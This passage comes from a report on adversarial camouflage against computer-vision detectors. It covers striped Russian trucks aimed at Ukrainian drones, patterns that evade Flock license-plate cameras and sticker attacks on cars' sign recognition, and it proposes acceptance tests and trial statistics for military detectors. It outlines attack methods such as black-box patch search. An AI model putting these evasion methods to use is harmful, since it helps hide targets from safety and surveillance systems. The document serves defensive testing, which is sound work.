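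All of these tests used visible light. A thermal camera records heat radiation, so two inks of different colors can look identical to it if they have the same temperature and emit heat equally well. A pattern that hides a truck from an ordinary camera may therefore have no effect on a thermal one. But an attacker could use materials that differ in temperature or in how they emit heat, and tests with printed colors don't cover that threat. If a detector uses both cameras, a printed pattern might disrupt only the visible image. The detector could still miss the truck, depending on how it combines the two images, so a second camera is not by itself evidence of robustness.

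## Reports of camouflage used against deployed systems

Unlike the vehicle studies, reports from the war in Ukraine do not identify the detector being attacked or compare the same vehicle with and without a pattern. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks painted in black and white stripes, which they said would confuse the tracking systems of Ukrainian drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reproduces one such picture, of a Kamaz truck, and quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who thinks the aim is almost certainly to make drone targeting harder.

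Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. One of its weapons is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that costs about $6,000. The operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack by itself.

### Striped trucks

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like design. Both cover the wheels and tires, which were left bare in the simulated car tests and probably helped detectors there. RFE/RL suggests the swirls are a newer design and the patterns are already evolving. But The War Zone's early report shows both, so two units may have painted their trucks differently at about the same time.

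Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colors, patterns and textures with labels, so patterns missing from its training images would affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin calls the striped trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from.

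This explanation doesn't require anyone to have optimized the stripes, and none of these reports says that Russia did. Unoptimized stripes are closer to the random control patterns in laboratory tests than to adversarial camouflage. Those controls badly disrupted one aerial detector but hardly affected others, so the stripes could work against one drone's software but not another's.

Any advantage from the paint may be brief. Humphreys expects that developers would have to retrain a model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and force them to retrain it again. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine is also adapting continuously, but gave no details. In an article from The Economist that Infobae published in Spanish, Brave1 claims to be adapting faster than the Russians.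 The War Zone points out that the paint could even help Ukraine if a detector were trained to look for these patterns, because little else on the battlefield resembles them.

Paint also does little against a thermal camera, especially at longer infrared wavelengths. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, argues that a drone operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes, and that the stripes would have little effect on an operator who did.

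A human operator can catch a target that the software misses only if the operator sees the unfiltered video. Brave1 says that a human always authorizes a strike, which prevents mistaken attacks but doesn't help find missed targets. An operator who watches the full video from one drone will probably spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. But if software searches the video from several drones and shows the operator only what it flags, the operator may never see a truck it missed. The War Zone also assumes that the paint is meant to work during this search phase. According to The Economist, people still control most combat drones remotely, but software will do more of the work as the number of drones grows.

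### Tires on aircraft

Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, its forces laid old tires on the wings of parked bombers, and The War Zone suggested that this was meant to confuse weapons that compare images of a target with stored images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tires as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. With tires on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

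The War Zone treats Moore's remark as confirmation of its theory. The remark carries some weight because she probably had access to test results that the public has not seen. But as quoted, she describes an effect on vision models in general, without giving a miss rate or naming a model, and her remark doesn't establish why Russia put the tires there.

RFE/RL also reports that Russia painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. The painting has the same aim as an appearing attack, though nobody has reported that an optimizer was involved. Some Russian drones now carry dazzle patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

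These cases show that an opponent can change the appearance of its equipment cheaply and repeatedly, but not how often the change works. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg, but a total like this can't show whether paint had any effect. Suppose 5 of 100 trucks hit in a later month had stripes. If 5% of all trucks on those roads were striped, the paint made no apparent difference. If 20% were striped, drones hit striped trucks only about a fifth as often as plain ones, though something else, such as safer routes, could explain the difference.

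The reports also don't identify the detector, its software version or any defense it uses. A truck might have survived because the detector missed it or because no drone flew past. Many of the articles show the same few photographs, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. RFE/RL and The Economist both quote Humphreys, and his laboratory's page, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), repeats his comments without adding a test.

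### Patterns against roadside cameras

Flock Safety sells US police and local governments cameras that record a passing car's license plate, make, color and type. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to stop such software from detecting a car or person. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to TechSpot, Swearingen said afterwards, "We proved it was effective."

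According to the security company Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. The car's wheels remained difficult to hide. Swearingen had built a system that generated a pattern, ran it through detection software, and adjusted it whenever the software found the object. Bitdefender reports that this took 31 million attempts. The gradient-free search proposed above for testing PAD would need only a million detector runs, which one person can evidently manage, at least against fast software.

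The physical evidence is much more limited than one would expect from the number of attempts. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the public demonstration was one test on one camera, and that Swearingen had released no raw logs, complete video or independent audit. The reports also don't mention a control drive in the same car without the wrap.

The project also reports tests against 11 detection models but acknowledges that no single pattern reliably fools all of them. Centrum.cz calls these production models, while *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes them as open-source. If Tsui is right, the Flock test was a transfer attack. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera operators can't retrain on them, which also prevents others from checking his claims. He also has a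 commercial interest, because the project sells patterned clothing.

Another project, Scarecrow, puts an optimized gray pattern on the frame around a license plate. Its developer, Max Harari, claims that the pattern reduces detection confidence from 0.84 to 0.00. However, he has not tested it on a real Flock camera, according to The Blaze's *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'* (2026).

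### Published attacks on commercial cars

In the best test of published attacks on products in use, the attacks mostly failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that read road signs with a camera. They rebuilt three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors, and optimized each on two publicly available detectors. They then drove the cars past the altered signs on the roof of a parking structure.

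Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, including one that could read both. The team tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern three times. The attack worked all three times in two combinations and never in the other 28. Its overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' original developers transferred them between models.

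All cars recognized the unaltered signs every time, so the study has the control that the reports from Ukraine lack. But with only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time. The team also estimates that its results apply to a third of US cars with sign recognition, but that estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only four models.

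Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One of the two attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published transfer rates were thus a poor guide to which product was vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success against a commercial car, but its attack altered speed limit signs to make the car misread them, not to hide them.

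Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the low success rate. In three of the four cars, once the system had seen a sign for one second, it remembered the sign for at least a minute, until the car had passed it. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the chances of overall success are

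hiding: x^m  appearing: 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five moments and x = 0.8, a hiding attack succeeds 33% of the time and an appearing attack more than 99.9% of the time. When the team applied this reasoning to its own measurements of one white-box hiding attack, the success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the whole approach. The formula assumes the moments are independent. But a pattern that fools the detector at one moment will probably fool it at the next, so the formula may underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed.

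Memory also can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance. The one car that did not retain signs in the memory test resisted all six attacks, while the car that was fooled by two of them did retain signs. The study doesn't cover an attacker who has a copy of the car's software, and it doesn't identify any defenses the cars might have. A low success rate for old transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an adaptive attack would perform against a particular product.

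### RAND's case that the military risk is low

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organization RAND concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They attached printed patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They had white-box access to three versions of Faster R-CNN trained on overhead images.

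Digital patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. The printed patches sometimes made a model mistake the Jeep for two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The report gives no miss rates for the flights. Two of the models were not meant for desert scenes, and one often labeled the unpatched Jeep a building. Hartnett's overhead patch study from the same year shares authors with this one, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

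The 100-foot limit applies to this camera and these patches. It depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, so a lens with five times the focal length would show the pattern as clearly from 500 feet, apart from haze and blur. The team also used a patch method from 2019 rather than the full-vehicle camouflage that researchers have since developed. RAND considered it infeasible to build adversarial patches into a moving vehicle's camouflage paint. The striped trucks show that repainting such vehicles is practical, but not that the paint fools a detector.

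RAND also argues that video protects the defender. Even if an attack succeeded in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds. RAND adds in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, which is unlikely because consecutive frames show the same pattern from nearly the same angle. With a 1% detection rate over 1,000 seconds of video, all 10 seconds of detections could come in one stretch as the drone passes over, leaving the vehicle undetected for the other 990.

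The report says attacks are difficult partly because the attacker needs to know so much about the target, but its own experiment on small images only weakly supports this. An attack with full knowledge reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attack without access to the model's design or training data still reduced it to 18%. The result doesn't carry over directly to printed patterns, because the images were very uniform and the attacker could alter every pixel, but it gives little reason to rely on secrecy.

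Later publications differ in emphasis but don't repeat the Jeep trial. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks may fail in real situations and argues that hacking the AI system is often more practical for an attacker with access to it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls attacks on a system's AI component "of high consequence" and says testing should include them. It focuses mainly on attackers who exploit cyber vulnerabilities, so it doesn't contradict RAND's finding about printed patches.

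The tires, and perhaps the stripes, fit RAND's point that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective than an optimized pattern. RAND also estimates that a military needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software, but that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. Ukraine could see the striped trucks in photographs posted online. A less conspicuous pattern that made a detector miss trucks might go unnoticed for much longer, because a missed truck doesn't trigger an alert.

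## Which physical tests acceptance should require

A printed pattern that defeats a detector may go unnoticed once the system is in use, so a buyer has to look for such patterns before accepting it. US policy already requires testing weapons against opponents who adapt, but it does not specify how to design those tests.

### What US policy requires

The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Testing and related measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A pattern that an enemy optimizes against the detector and prints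 on a tarpaulin seems to be such a countermeasure.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required measures to "ensure" such performance, and the same clause named adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. Scharre (2023), a defense analyst at the think tank CNAS, calls the newer wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. However, the newer clause is more specific because it mentions countermeasures, and the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure".

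The military services must also design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The matching test rule is weaker, because it requires only proof that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the design requirements for a detector don't mention printed patterns, the detector can meet them without being tested against any. The directive doesn't mention patches, and it doesn't specify who should design the countermeasures in a test or how much those designers should know about the system. It leaves standards for realistic operational tests to the Pentagon's test office and guidance on testing AI to its chief digital and AI officer.

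The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms. It applies to an armed drone's software for pointing out possible targets to an operator, but not to the same software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even though a pattern that hides a truck from one would also hide it from the other.

The directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. It lists decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, but it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. A detector that misses a hidden truck misses an objective, but one that reports a civilian bus as a military truck could lead to an unintended engagement. Most patch research is about attacks that hide objects, so a test plan copied from it would neglect the errors that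 matter most under the directive.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell, in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to June 5 and thinks it could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The 90 days ended on September 3, so buyers need to check whether a new text has replaced the 2023 wording.

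Two other recent documents affect how a buyer could organize a test. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, a September 2026 software instruction connects operational evaluation with the automated pipelines that build and deliver software, and requires contracts to give the department enough intellectual property and data rights to maintain and modify its software. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 28 memo on counter-drone systems that directs offices to reuse one another's test results and to treat delay as a risk.

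| Text | Status | Relevance to printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding policy within the department | Requires tests against adaptive adversaries and further tests after changes |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Presidential order to the department | Requires an updated directive |
| Software instruction (September 2026) | Binding policy within the department | Can give testers access to code and link tests to software updates |
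| Counter-drone memo (September 2026) | Order from the Secretary | Affects how fast approvals must be and which tests offices may repeat |
| Test sequence in the next table | Proposal | Specifies the attacks and field trials |

None of the four official texts is a statute. They bind the department but not its suppliers, so a supplier has to undergo a particular patch test only if the contract requires it. The directive separately requires a legal review under domestic and international law, but it doesn't tie that review to any particular robustness test.

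### A proposed test sequence

The sequence below is for a detector with an empirical defense and covers one attack campaign. The test team should be independent of the supplier and have the complete system, including the weights and the defense's code. Most of the digital steps come before the field session because they need only computing time and help the team decide which patterns to print.

| Step | What the test team does | Evidence for including it |
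|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | Tests the object with no pattern, an ordinary pattern, a random print and a fixed patch, with the defense on and off | Jedi made some adversarial clothes more effective than they were with no defense |
| 2. End-to-end attack | Optimizes a pattern through the complete system, using surrogate gradients where necessary | Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) lost nearly all its benefit on COCO photographs |
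| 3. Attack on the specific defense | Adds the defense's own mask, filter or alarm to the attack objective | The GARD evaluators' gray patch did more damage than the developers' own adaptive attack |
| 4. Attack without gradients | Searches for a pattern using only the system's outputs | Nobody has yet shown whether PAD is robust or just hard to optimize against |
| 5. Transfer from an ensemble | Tests a pattern optimized against several other defenses | Such clothes raised the attack success rate (ASR) against IDBD from 25% to 70% |
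| 6. Size sweep | Enlarges the pattern in steps until it covers the whole object | Feature Norm Clip stopped helping at 1.5 times the standard patch width |
| 7. Several patches | Puts two or more patterns on and around the object | ObjectSeeker could certify only about 5% of objects against two patches on them |
| 8. Appearing attack | Places patterns where there is no target | Ad-YOLO barely reduced such false detections on one detector and increased them on five |
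| 9. Field session | Prints the patterns at full scale on operational materials and films them at operational ranges, angles and light levels | Jedi did best of nine defenses against one pattern in rendered images but ranked fifth on film |
| 10. Second optimization | Revises the patterns after the first field session and prints them again | A decal that did almost nothing beyond its control became more effective after Shrestha and colleagues changed the optimization |
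| 11. Retest | Repeats the digital attacks after every model update, and the field session after major ones | Detectors that Bayer and colleagues retrained on new patches lost some resistance to older ones |

### What each control measures

Suppose a team measures these miss rates for a truck, in percent:

| Surface | Defense off | Defense on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 10 | 14 |
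| Random print | 15 | 22 |
| Fixed pattern | 80 | 25 |
| Adaptive pattern | 55 | 65 |

A supplier that reports only the fixed pattern can claim that the defense reduces misses from 80% to 25%. The 80% miss rate without the defense also shows that the print works, since a badly made print would not have hidden the truck from the detector with or without the defense. With the defense on, the fixed pattern causes only slightly more misses than a random print, so the defense has removed nearly all of the effect gained by optimizing the pattern.

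With the defense on, the adaptive pattern hides the truck 65% of the time, 43 percentage points more than the random print. The defense makes detection worse on this pattern, which hides the truck only 55% of the time with the defense off. But an informed enemy would choose the best pattern for each system, so the fair comparison is 80% without the defense and 65% with it, a small improvement and much less than the results with the fixed pattern suggest.

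The random print matters because an unfamiliar surface alone can cause misses. In rendered tests on the detector FCOS, Zhang and colleagues measured a person AP of only 63.67 for the undefended model when the clothes had a random texture. The noise-trained model scored 91.56 on the same texture, and the model with Segment and Complete scored 29.60.

### Getting the most from the digital attacks

The end-to-end attack and the attack on the specific defense can fail for different reasons, so the team should try both and score only the final output of the complete system. The team also needs a log of what the defense did to each image, to confirm that the software ran.

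The team should build the ensemble from models and defenses that an enemy could download. The September software instruction makes this easier because it requires a list of all third-party components in the department's software. If the list includes a public detector, the ensemble should include it.

The size sweep needs a newly optimized pattern at each size, because an enemy with a larger tarpaulin can also print more detail on it. Zhang and colleagues kept the digital patch at 300 by 300 pixels throughout, which was sensible for isolating the effect of size, but an acceptance test should allow more pixels on larger patches.

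The team should use a separate objective to optimize patches for appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that aren't there. It should place these patches on bare ground, buildings and civilian vehicles, and count how often the system reports a military target.

### Printing and filming

The field session should use the deployed system's camera, lens and video compression. Woo and Lee cite research by Wei and colleagues, which found that a patch's effectiveness varied greatly with the camera's image processing. A result from a phone camera may therefore not hold for a drone's camera.

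The team should also measure the prints before using them. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, the roof patch was 200 by 160 pixels, but the printed version was about 1,189 by 841 mm. The printed patch is 13% wider in proportion to its height, so someone probably stretched or cropped the design. A distorted print can weaken an attack and make the detector look more robust than it is. Using a glossy material when the enemy would use matte paint, or stiff board when the enemy would use cloth, can have the same effect.

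The shortest test distance should be the closest at which the system has to detect the object. The longest should be one at which it reliably detects the object without a pattern, since a miss beyond that distance is little evidence about the pattern. Between these distances, the team should cover every direction, camera elevation and light level in which the system has to work. For clothing, it should recruit wearers of different builds, because a pattern sits differently on a shorter or heavier person. The two people in the clothing trial were both between 178 and 188 cm tall.

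Each session should include all surfaces in random order, with plain runs at the beginning and end. If the two plain runs differ, the light or the camera has probably changed. The team should pass the footage through the system's tracker and record how long it loses the object, because single-frame misses may not matter to an operator. A tracker doesn't necessarily protect the system, though. Woo and Lee mention a printable attack by Long and colleagues that disrupts tracking as well as detection.

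After the first session, the team knows how the printed colors look to the camera, how much detail survives and which patterns the defense removed. It should add this information to the simulation, optimize again and print a second set. With only one attempt, the supplier's defense could pass because of mistakes in the first simulation, whereas an enemy who sees a pattern fail can print another.

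### Retesting after an update

The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Fast retraining is useful when an enemy introduces a new paint scheme, but it also changes the weights, so results from earlier tests with adaptive patterns no longer apply to the system in use.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, the department has to check that further changes haven't degraded "critical safety features". The directive doesn't specify whether a patch defense counts as one, so the contract should name it as one. If an autonomous weapon needed senior approval, a modified version also needs a new review when the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially.

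Printing new patterns for every software update would be impractical, but the digital tests can run automatically. They can be part of software delivery, which the September instruction links to evaluation. For each update, the team should rerun the stored footage of every earlier pattern and optimize new patterns against the new weights. Bayer and colleagues took about 3.5 hours to produce a patch on one consumer graphics card, so several cards could produce a set overnight, although a slow defense would take longer.

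Stored footage can't contain a patch made for weights that were trained after filming. The team therefore needs to print new patches when an update changes the defense or the camera, when the digital results become clearly worse, and at regular intervals even if neither happens.

### Whether testers should have full access to the model

Suppliers can object that an enemy will rarely have the weights, so a white-box test measures an unrealistic threat. The tests on commercial cars partly support this objection, since most of the published transfer attacks failed. But an enemy may not need the weights if it can run the detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchBandit, an attack that uses only the boxes and confidence scores a detector outputs.

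PatchBandit starts with a small patch of random colors. In each round it picks a position, usually of a kind that has worked so far but sometimes of another kind. It then runs the detector on many slightly different versions of the patch and shifts the colors towards the versions that lowered the detector's confidence most. If several rounds bring no improvement, it enlarges the patch. An attack counts as successful if confidence in the object's original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

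| Undefended detector | Success rate | Median patch size, share of image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS, a transformer-based detector | 59.1% | 8.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many times the attack has to run the detector. For YOLOv5, one table gives a median of 1,079 queries and another gives 49. For Faster R-CNN, they give 177 and 8. In both cases, the larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller one, plus one. The smaller numbers therefore probably count rounds of 22 runs each, and the extra run is the one on the original image. For YOLOS, both tables give 290, which would mean about 6,400 runs if it also counts rounds.

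At 30 images a second, even 1,079 runs take only 36 seconds. With PAD, which needs about 30 seconds per image, they would take about nine hours. An attack on a defended detector might need many more runs, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues didn't test any defended detectors.

PatchBandit is far from a practical way to hide a truck. It makes a new patch for each digital image, whereas a printed pattern has to work from many positions. On YOLOv5, the median patch is 29% as wide as a square image, so it may cover much of the object. The results include no random patch of the same size as a control. A changed label can also count as a success, as when a boat became a cat, but a military truck labeled as a bus may still attract an operator's attention. The Faster R-CNN result needs checking because the paper lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for it, while its definition of success requires 0.25.

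The physical evidence consists of four photographs of bottles at distances of 40 to 54 cm. With the printed patch, YOLOv5 labeled the original bottle as a chair in one photograph and a TV monitor in another. It still recognized two other bottles, one with a confidence of 0.81, but drew their boxes in the wrong place.

PatchBandit is therefore stronger evidence against relying on secret weights than it is of what an enemy can do in the field. To use such an attack, an enemy needs a working copy of the system that reveals scores, or at least boxes. An enemy can recover one from an attack drone that crashes or fails to explode, and can get any commercially sold detector more easily. The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms, which would be unnecessary if enemies never got hold of the hardware. Those mechanisms may protect the weights without hiding the detector's outputs.

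Full access is also the most efficient way to find a weakness. If a white-box attack fails after a serious effort, attackers with less access are unlikely to do better. A failed black-box attack is much less reassuring, because the team may have run out of time. The score-only attack is still useful as a check for gradient masking. If it beats the white-box attack, the defense is probably masking gradients.

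However, buyers should not treat the white-box result as a forecast. A report should give separate results for full access, score-only access and transfer from other models. A detector that fails only when the attacker has full access may still be worth buying if the supplier can replace the weights quickly and an operator watches the unfiltered video. The buyer is then knowingly relying on secrecy, and should have a plan for when an enemy captures a working unit.

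### Cost and delay

The digital steps need graphics cards and a few skilled people. Field sessions are more expensive, but sensible planning keeps them manageable. Suppose a team flies a drone around a truck covered in turn with six surfaces: plain paint, ordinary camouflage, a random print, a fixed pattern, an adaptive pattern and one made against an ensemble. It films each surface from three altitudes at three light levels. Each orbit covers every direction, so the team needs 54 orbits, which take nine hours at ten minutes each. Changing the surfaces and waiting for the right light will probably take longer than the flying. Repeated trials and further campaigns multiply the time and expense, but the team can run the undefended detector and later software versions on the same footage.

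The objection about delay is harder to answer. Under the September memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and approvers should grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. This is reasonable, since troops under attack may be better off with an imperfect detector than with none. Under the proposed sequence, a buyer could still grant a time-limited approval after the controls and the digital attacks, restrict the system to uses in which people also watch the video, and complete the field session before full acceptance.

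Reusing another service's results also saves time if the tested configuration is the same. The memo forbids repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For printed patterns, new weights should count as a material change because an adaptive pattern depends on them. A different camera or operating altitude should also count.

Some officials want to rely more on performance in use. In an October letter about Project Agincourt, a program to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, two of its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises are a cheap way to test detectors against printed patterns, because the vehicles, drones and crews are already there and an opposing team can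 bring the prints. Combat is a poor test, since commanders see what the detector found but usually not what it missed. A competition will favor the wrong system if all the entrants face the same fixed patterns.

### Keeping the patterns secret

A supplier that receives the test patterns can train the detector on them, and an enemy who obtains them gets a working design. Both are reasons for the buyer to keep the patterns, the optimization code and the raw footage secret.

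But secrecy makes the results hard to check. A supplier that fails may fairly ask whether the prints worked as intended, whether the software was set up correctly, and whether a plain print would have caused the same failure. The buyer can answer much of this by releasing the control results, the system logs and the miss rates for each range and angle, without showing the pattern. A second government team with the same clearance should get everything, including the pattern, and try to reproduce a sample of the results. This would also let other services reuse the findings.

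The supplier needs examples to repair a weakness, so after a failed test the buyer could release some of the patterns. The buyer could then reuse them as fixed patches in later tests to check whether the repair works on known examples, but only new patterns optimized against the repaired system would count as adaptive attacks. During outdoor trials, anyone with a camera or a satellite image might copy the pattern on a truck, so teams can cover the vehicle between runs.

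### Whether simulation can replace field days

Simulation is inexpensive and repeatable, and under the directive the department is to use automated tools such as modeling and simulation "whenever feasible" when it tests changes to software after initial operational testing.

Simulated and physical tests rank both attacks and defenses differently. In the aerial study by Woo and Lee, the strips around the car won the digital test, but the roof patch was more dangerous in the physical one, so a team that printed only the digital winner would have missed it. LGS did much better on film than on rendered clothes, and a team that relied on the renderings would have dismissed it.

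Simulation can overstate or understate a patch's effect, so a poor simulated score alone shouldn't decide whether a defense is accepted. The team should print the pattern that caused the score and test it physically. It should also print several patterns that differ in type and placement, rather than the top few from one simulation, which may all depend on the same unrealistic feature.

To check the simulator against field results, the team should recreate the filmed ranges, angles and light levels in simulation and compare the miss rates for each surface. If the simulated and field rates agree for both the controls and the adversarial patterns, the simulator can reasonably fill in the conditions between those filmed. Agreement on plain trucks alone isn't enough, because a simulator may reproduce the truck well and the printed colors badly. Conditions outside the filmed range, such as a higher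 altitude or a wet surface, still need field trials.

### What a certified defense may skip

A valid certificate covers every pattern within its limits, so for certified objects the team can skip the end-to-end attack, the attack on the specific defense, the gradient-free search and the ensemble transfer. It can also skip the size sweep up to the certified size and the second optimization for patches within that size.

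Certification saves less testing than it seems to, because ObjectSeeker could certify only a minority of objects when the patch was on the object. The remaining objects need the same attack tests as objects protected by an empirical defense. The team also has to test larger patterns, additional patches, full clothing and vehicle paint, which fall outside the usual certified limits. Tests of appearing attacks are still necessary because the certificates discussed here cover only hiding attacks.

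The controls remain necessary too. A certificate doesn't limit false alarms on ordinary scenes, and a box that covers only a small part of the object may satisfy the proof. The buyer should therefore look at the actual boxes and decide whether an operator could use them.

The team still needs field work to check the proof's assumption that a patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Exposure changes, glare, lens blur and video compression can all spread the pattern's effect beyond its edge. The team can film the same scene several times with a plain board, then with several very different prints, and compare the pixels outside the board. Those pixels will vary slightly at random even between the plain-board videos. If the prints cause larger differences than this random variation, the certificate doesn't strictly apply to this camera, even if the defense works well in practice.

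These prints don't need optimization, which makes the session much simpler. All black, all white and a coarse checkerboard would be a reasonable start. The team also has to confirm that the largest board the enemy might use stays within the certified number of pixels at the shortest operational range. After a model update, the team can recompute the certificates on labeled footage from the operational camera. It needs new prints only if the camera, the video processing or the expected patch size has changed.

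## How many trials a pass requires

A field session produces counts, such as 29 drone passes over a patterned truck without a miss. The buyer needs to know what those counts imply about passes the team didn't fly. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) explains how to calculate this for instruments that search for contraband. NASA uses the same calculation to approve crack inspections for crewed spacecraft, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021).

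### Independent trials

Suppose a detector misses the truck in exactly 10% of passes. It finds the truck once with probability 0.9, and n times in a row with probability 0.9^n if the passes are independent:

0.9^28 = 0.052  0.9^29 = 0.047

A detector that misses 10% or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 passes without a miss. This is what it means to say that 29 clean trials support a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048, so the team needs 59 clean trials. In general, n is the smallest whole number that is at least

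log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

where C is the confidence and p the highest acceptable miss rate.

If the plan allows one miss, the team also has to count the ways a bad detector could miss exactly once. The chance of at most one miss is 0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1). It is 0.052 for 45 trials and 0.048 for 46, so the plan needs 46. The same method gives the other figures:

| Misses | Trials needed for a 10% limit | Trials needed for a 5% limit | Limit supported by only 29 trials |
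|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 15.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 20.2% |

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, derives the same 29 and 46, but its summary swaps the two percentages and gives 95% reliability at 90% confidence. Twenty-nine clean trials support 95% reliability at only 77% confidence, so a contract should state which percentage is the reliability and which is the confidence.

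If a detector misses once in 29 trials, the team has not yet shown that it is good enough, though it may still be. Good detectors often fail the shortest plan, which allows no misses in 29 trials. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 56% chance of passing that plan but an 88% chance of passing one that allows up to two misses in 61 trials, so a supplier confident in its product should prefer the longer test.

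The team has to choose the plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 29 trials, sees one miss, and then runs 17 more trials to reach 46. A detector that misses 10% of the time then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%.

Koshti and colleagues describe a method that can work with as few as ten flawed specimens because it uses the strength of each signal instead of just a hit or miss. A detector's confidence score might serve as such a signal. But the method assumes that signals follow a particular distribution, and the scores an optimized pattern produces may not, so counting misses is safer.

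### Why video frames are not independent trials

All these figures assume independent trials with a constant miss rate. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the next. Attack papers still tend to report results per frame. For example, *UV-Attack* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 82% of video frames for printed clothes.

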